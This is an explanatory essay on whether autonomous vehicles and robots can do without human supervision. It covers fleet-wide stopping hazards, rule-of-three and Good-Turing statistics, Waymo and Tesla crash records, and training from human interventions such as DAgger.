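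Stopping can also be safe for one car but not for a fleet. A single car that pauses at a dark intersection delays a few people. If dozens stop at once, they can block a fire engine's route, and their own recovery crews may be unable to reach them. Engineers who test the fallback on one car at a time will miss this problem.

Smith argues that this affects how regulators should classify the cars. He thinks Level 3 is arguably a more accurate label than Level 4 if a car waiting for advice pauses in a live lane in a way a human driver would not. He has proposed a minimum standard for what counts as a safe stop, and wants companies and local officials to plan for emergencies in which communications fail or remote staff receive too many requests.

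During the blackout, Waymo eventually paused its service and told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. A car that pulled over as soon as a remote agent's answer was late would cause much less trouble than one that waited in the intersection. But it has to move while the way to the kerb is still clear, because once traffic has closed in around it, neither the car nor a remote agent can get it out of the lane.

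## Can testing and experience in service make supervision unnecessary?

Human supervision costs money and sometimes fails. An operator could do without it after showing that the robot is safe enough alone. One way to show this is to run the robot and count its failures, but the worst failures are so rare that this takes a very long time.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a robot has made n trips without a failure. If it fails with probability p on each trip, and the trips are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a clean record unlikely, so we can reject every rate for which this chance is below 5 percent. The highest rate we can't reject satisfies

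(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Under the **rule of three**, if there are no failures in n trials, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. For example, 3,000 trips without a failure put the rate below about one in 1,000.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to deaths on the road. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was lower. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

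That is the most favourable case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars killed people as often as human drivers do, they would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths along the way, before a company could estimate the rate to within 20 percent. That would take the same hundred cars about 400 years. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars injure people less often than human drivers do.

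Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that autonomous cars were safe before they went on sale. Fleets are now far larger. Waymo had recorded a little over 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026 (Waymo, 2026) and 271.3 million by the end of June, according to its safety data. At about 51 million miles a quarter, a fleet covers 275 million miles in about 16 months. But Waymo drove these miles in service, so it exposed the public to the risk while measuring it.

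Simulation can produce evidence faster. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-Event Simulation*, O'Kelly and colleagues (2018) made dangerous traffic more common in a simulator than on the road, then corrected for this when estimating the chance of a crash. In a highway scenario, this was 2 to 20 times faster than simulating ordinary traffic. The estimate depends on the researchers' description of normal traffic, so it can't include hazards that the description leaves out.

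### When most surprises happen only once

Engineers also use testing to find faults and fix them. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, showed with an invented example why this might achieve very little. Suppose a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles, and its developer tests it for a billion miles. The result depends on how many kinds of surprise there are:

| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
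|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Once in 100 million miles | Once in 100 billion miles |
| Share of kinds met during testing | Nearly all | About 1% |
| Surprises before any fixes | One per million miles | One per million miles |
| Surprises after fixing every kind met | One per 22 billion miles | One per 1.01 million miles |

If there are 100 kinds of problem, each turns up about ten times during testing, and the chance of missing any particular one is e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. If there are 100,000 kinds, the engineers fix about a thousand of them, and the car fails only 1 percent less often. Both cars start with the same overall failure rate, so the developer can't tell from it which situation applies.

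Statisticians call a distribution **heavy-tailed** if very rare events together make up a large share of the total. *Curse of rarity*, a 2022 paper on the same problem, attributes the difficulty to the rarity of dangerous events combined with the enormous variety of driving conditions. Koopman and Widen argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that this also affects safety standards, which focus on reducing the risk from hazards engineers have already identified.

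In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman points out that retraining a network on a problem case doesn't always correct its behaviour, and suspects that correcting it is harder when one network does everything from camera image to steering.

The heavy tail is a hypothesis, and Koopman put a question mark after it in his 2018 slides. Even if the tail of rare situations is heavy, a car that meets them isn't necessarily unsafe. A developer can measure the total rate of harm directly, including harm from surprises nobody had seen before. Koopman writes that the aim was only ever to catch enough cases to make the remaining risk acceptable.

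### How likely is the next surprise to be new?

A developer can estimate how much of the tail is still unseen. The method comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked together on wartime codebreaking, and Good published it in 1953. If a fleet has had N incidents, and N₁ kinds of incident have occurred exactly once, the **Good-Turing estimate** is

P(the next incident is of a new kind) ≈ N₁ / N

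This is because a past incident picked at random is unlike all the others only if its kind occurred exactly once, and the chance of that is N₁/N. The next incident should have roughly the same chance of being unlike all the past ones.

Suppose a fleet has had 10,000 incidents, and 300 kinds of incident occurred only once. The chance that the next incident is of a new kind is then about 3 percent. If the engineers could fix every kind they had seen without causing new problems, the incident rate would fall to about 3 percent of its old value.

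The estimate also distinguishes Koopman's two cases. Both developers record about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. If there are 100,000 kinds of surprise, about 990 of those recorded would be the only one of their kind, so the next surprise would be 99 percent likely to be of a new kind. If there are 100 kinds, probably no kind would occur only once.

The estimate depends on how finely people sort the incidents. Waymo's public data put every crash into one of 11 types, which are useful for comparing its cars with human drivers but don't show whether a crash had a new cause. With very fine categories, every incident is unique and the estimate is always 100 percent. The estimate also covers only incidents that somebody noticed, and it doesn't measure how harmful a new kind of incident would be.

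### Waymo's crash record

Waymo provides the best evidence that a robot can work in the open world without a person watching it continuously. Its analysis covers the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

Waymo's crash data come from the reports it must file with NHTSA, regardless of who was at fault. The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for the same areas. It covers only passenger vehicles on the types of road in the study, which exclude freeways. Crash rates differ between neighbourhoods, so the researchers weight the benchmark toward the places where Waymo drives most. They also adjust the human injury figure upward, because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

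| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Most of the reduction would remain without the adjustment for unreported crashes. The human injury rate would then be about 2.6 per million miles, and the reduction would be about 74 percent. The airbag comparison has no such adjustment and shows the same reduction as the injury figure.

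The benefit varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes.

This is Waymo's own analysis, although it uses public data and methods from peer-reviewed papers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety separately studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers judged for themselves which crashes were serious enough to report to the police and counted 64, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. That was 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), though in Austin Waymo's rate was higher than that of human drivers. In Waymo's later data, its injury crashes in Austin were 84 percent below the benchmark. The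 difference could come from better software, chance or counting different kinds of crash.

Together, the two studies are strong evidence that Waymo's service has fewer ordinary crashes than human drivers on the city streets where it operates. The 2022 paper on rarity described autonomous vehicles as still significantly less safe than human drivers, which is no longer true of Waymo.

### What the record leaves open

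The figure for serious crashes rests on about three events, compared with about 58 for the benchmark. If we treat the benchmark as exact, a count of three is consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent. That is still a large improvement. For single cities, the evidence is thinner. Waymo had no serious crashes in three of the five, so the rule of three applies:

| City | Driverless miles | Highest serious-crash rate the record allows, per million miles | Human benchmark |
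|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles record is clearly better than the benchmark, and the Austin record just passes. Over the same distance as in Atlanta, human drivers would have had about two serious crashes on average, and about 15 percent of the time they would have had none by chance.

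Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to compare its death rate with that of human drivers. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles. In January, Zipper (2026) argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the cars' advantage was unproven. That argument still holds for deaths but is now hard to defend for injuries.

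Rarer failures may not have occurred yet. If a fault kills one person every billion miles on average, there is a 76 percent chance that it has killed no one in 271 million miles. At Waymo's current pace of about 200 million miles a year, that fault would kill one person every five years on average.

Mileage is also a poor measure of experience with events that affect many cars at once. A fleet can drive millions of miles in a city and go through only one large blackout, or no earthquake at all. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman points out that the cars in a fleet don't act independently, as separate drivers do. If 98 percent of 1,000 cars handle a city-wide power cut correctly, the other 20 are in trouble at once.

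Crash rates do not count dangerous behaviour that causes no collision, such as when Waymo's cars drove into freeway work zones and past a stopped school bus. The comparison also leaves out the roads where the freeway incidents happened.

Past miles also support a conclusion about future ones only if the car and its surroundings stay the same. The safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, makes this assumption explicit, and Waymo's service does not meet it:

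- **Software.** Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions, because splitting them would leave too few for a comparison. Suppose that only the last quarter's 51 million miles reflected the present software. With no serious crashes in that quarter, the rule of three would limit the rate to 0.06 per million miles, still well below the benchmark. With no deaths, it would limit the death rate only to about 5.9 per 100 million miles, more than five times the national figure.
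- **Places.** The analysis covers five areas, and Waymo had expanded to 15 cities by August. None of the five has much snow. Quartz notes that the data come only from urban roads that the company had mapped beforehand.

New software is usually meant to be better, so crash rates from miles driven on older versions may well understate how safe the cars are now. But an update can also introduce a fault that could not have appeared in those miles. Waymo therefore relies on a separate safety assessment before each release, then uses the crash record to check that process.

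Waymo's cars had remote assistance throughout, which the company describes as part of the reason it has been able to expand safely. Its record therefore shows that robotaxis can have fewer injury crashes than human drivers without anyone watching the road, but not how they would perform without remote assistance.

### Turning interventions into training data

The robot can also learn each time a person helps, which solves a problem with training it only on recordings of a skilled person. After such training, a small mistake puts the robot in a situation the recordings don't cover, where it has no examples to follow and is likely to make another mistake.

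Suppose a robot makes a mistake on one step in 1,000 and, once off course, keeps making mistakes until the end of a 100-step task. On average it makes about five wrong steps per task. If it could recover immediately, it would average 0.1. In general, the number of errors can grow with the square of the task's length when the robot can't recover, but only in proportion to the length when it can.

In 2011 Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", to teach recovery:

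1. Train the robot on an expert's demonstrations.
2. Let it act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert label each one with the correct action.
4. Add these examples to the data, retrain and repeat.

The expert has to give correct steering commands for a car they aren't controlling, which people find difficult. In 2019 Kelly and colleagues introduced a human-gated version, HG-DAgger, in which the expert watches and takes over when the robot gets into trouble. The robot learns from what the expert does until they hand back control, so an override prevents an accident and also shows the robot how to recover from that situation.

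More recent systems combine corrections with reinforcement learning, so the robot can outperform its teacher. Luo, Xu and colleagues described one in *Science Robotics* in 2025, for precise tasks such as assembling electronics. After 1 to 2.5 hours of real-world training per task, the robot arms succeeded almost every time. On average, they succeeded about twice as often as robots trained by imitation and worked 1.8 times as fast.

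The company Physical Intelligence applied a similar idea to a much larger model, π*0.6, in November 2025. The model learned from demonstrations, its own attempts, and corrections by people who took over remotely. On some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding laundry, this training more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

Delivery robots show a similar trend on the street. The Baemin robots now need far fewer interventions per delivery than at first, though Woowa Brothers has not shown how much of the drop came from training on those interventions.

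These large gains are good evidence that supervision can reduce the need for supervision. They are largest for problems that recur. Halving the failure rate in making espresso takes many attempts. A situation that occurs once in the life of a fleet provides at most one correction. The robot also gets no correction when the supervisor misses a mistake.

### Why a fall in interventions can mislead

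A company can reduce how often its robot needs help by running it on easier streets, without improving the robot. Suppose a delivery robot needs help once every 100 miles on busy streets and once every 10,000 miles on quiet ones. If busy streets make up 20 percent of its driving, it needs help about once every 480 miles. If the company cuts that share to 5 percent, it needs help about once every 1,680 miles.

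The number of interventions also depends on the supervisors and on the rules for when the robot asks for help. Supervisors who have come to trust a robot may intervene later or miss more of its mistakes. A developer can program the robot to ask less often, as Waymo did for dark traffic lights after the San Francisco blackout. Overrides by safety drivers also fall to zero when a company removes those drivers.

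Even a real fall in interventions mostly reflects progress on common problems. If 990 of every 1,000 interventions are for parked vans and the other ten prevent serious crashes, a robot that learns to handle parked vans will need 99 percent fewer interventions but will be just as dangerous without supervision. California stopped collecting disengagement reports because they had a similar weakness.

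The number of interventions that prevented harm is a better measure than the total number of interventions. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers replay an incident in simulation to work out what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over. This count relies on the simulator correctly predicting how other road users would have reacted.

### Is supervision only a stage of development?

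Tesla is the clearest example of a company that treats supervision as temporary. It began removing the safety monitors from its robotaxis on 22 January 2026, and in August *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that their removal in Austin seemed to be complete. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reported that in October the company promised unsupervised driving in customers' own cars the following year.

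In July Tesla's AI chief cited more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Even if "notable" means a crash with an injury, this is weak evidence of safety. A fleet that crashed at the human rate in Waymo's Austin benchmark would average about 1.2 injury crashes over that distance, and would have a 29 percent chance of having none.

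Tesla's driverless cars have now covered more miles, and their safety record is worse. Su (2026), in Tencent News, puts their total at nearly 3.2 million kilometres, or about 2 million miles, by the end of September. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counted 24 driverless crashes in NHTSA's data for the same period. There were three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. Several of the May to July crashes had therefore already happened when Tesla made its claim.

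Mileage grew faster than crashes, although Motorhead presents the record as a decline in safety. There were roughly 16 to 24 crashes per million miles up to the July claim, and about 9 to 11 from then until the end of September. Many such crashes are minor. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) covers eight crashes, and according to the Turkish site Webtekno, four of them happened in driverless service at about 8 kilometres per hour or less. Motorhead's account includes one driverless crash that put somebody in hospital. One such crash in 2 million miles does not suggest that the car is unusually dangerous, but this is far too little evidence to establish that it is safe.

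Tesla's system also still involves people. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote operator was driving, three of them since January. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. For Tesla, "unsupervised" means that nobody in the car is watching the road, but a remote operator may still have to drive when the car cannot continue.

One can argue that supervision is temporary without relying on Tesla. Human drivers also have incomplete models, and nobody supervises them remotely. Koopman acknowledges that they eventually meet something entirely new and usually cope. If a robot's total rate of harm is low enough without help, the gaps in its model are no reason to keep a person involved. But predictions of when robots will reach that point have a poor record. Zilberstein recalls that in 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin expected self-driving cars to be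 available to everyone within five years.

Zilberstein instead makes human help part of the design. He calls a system **strong** if it plans with that help in mind and always stays in a live state, and **weak** if it can't always do so. A strong system might refuse an instruction that leads to a dead end, or wait to give people more time. It still needs human help to finish some tasks, but its safety does not depend on people responding quickly. Whether a system is strong depends on the assumptions its designers make about people, including that somebody will respond eventually.

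In *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015), the historian and engineer David Mindell goes further and considers full autonomy the wrong goal. He studied undersea vehicles, aircraft and spacecraft, and found that automation tended to move people's work to another place or time rather than eliminate it. He would rather measure progress by how well people and machines work together. Perseverance fits his account well, since it does most of its own driving but uses maps on which people have marked the sand. However, his examples are mostly expensive machines with expert crews, and a robotaxi company has a much stronger incentive to remove people. Waymo has already taken the driver out of the car, a step Mindell was sceptical about.

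Koopman thinks robotaxis need remote assistants except in tightly restricted conditions, and will for a long time. He also rejects the companies' description of the assistants' help as optional advice, because when a car requests help determining whether a light is red, it has no other way to get the answer.

The companies could help settle this disagreement with data they have not published. They have records of every request, the answer, and often what the car did before the answer arrived. They could use these records to estimate how often the answer prevented a dangerous action, how often it only saved time, and how often it made things worse. If answers very rarely prevented dangerous actions, remote staff would mainly keep traffic moving, as in Zilberstein's strong system. If they often did, the staff would be partly responsible for the low crash rate.
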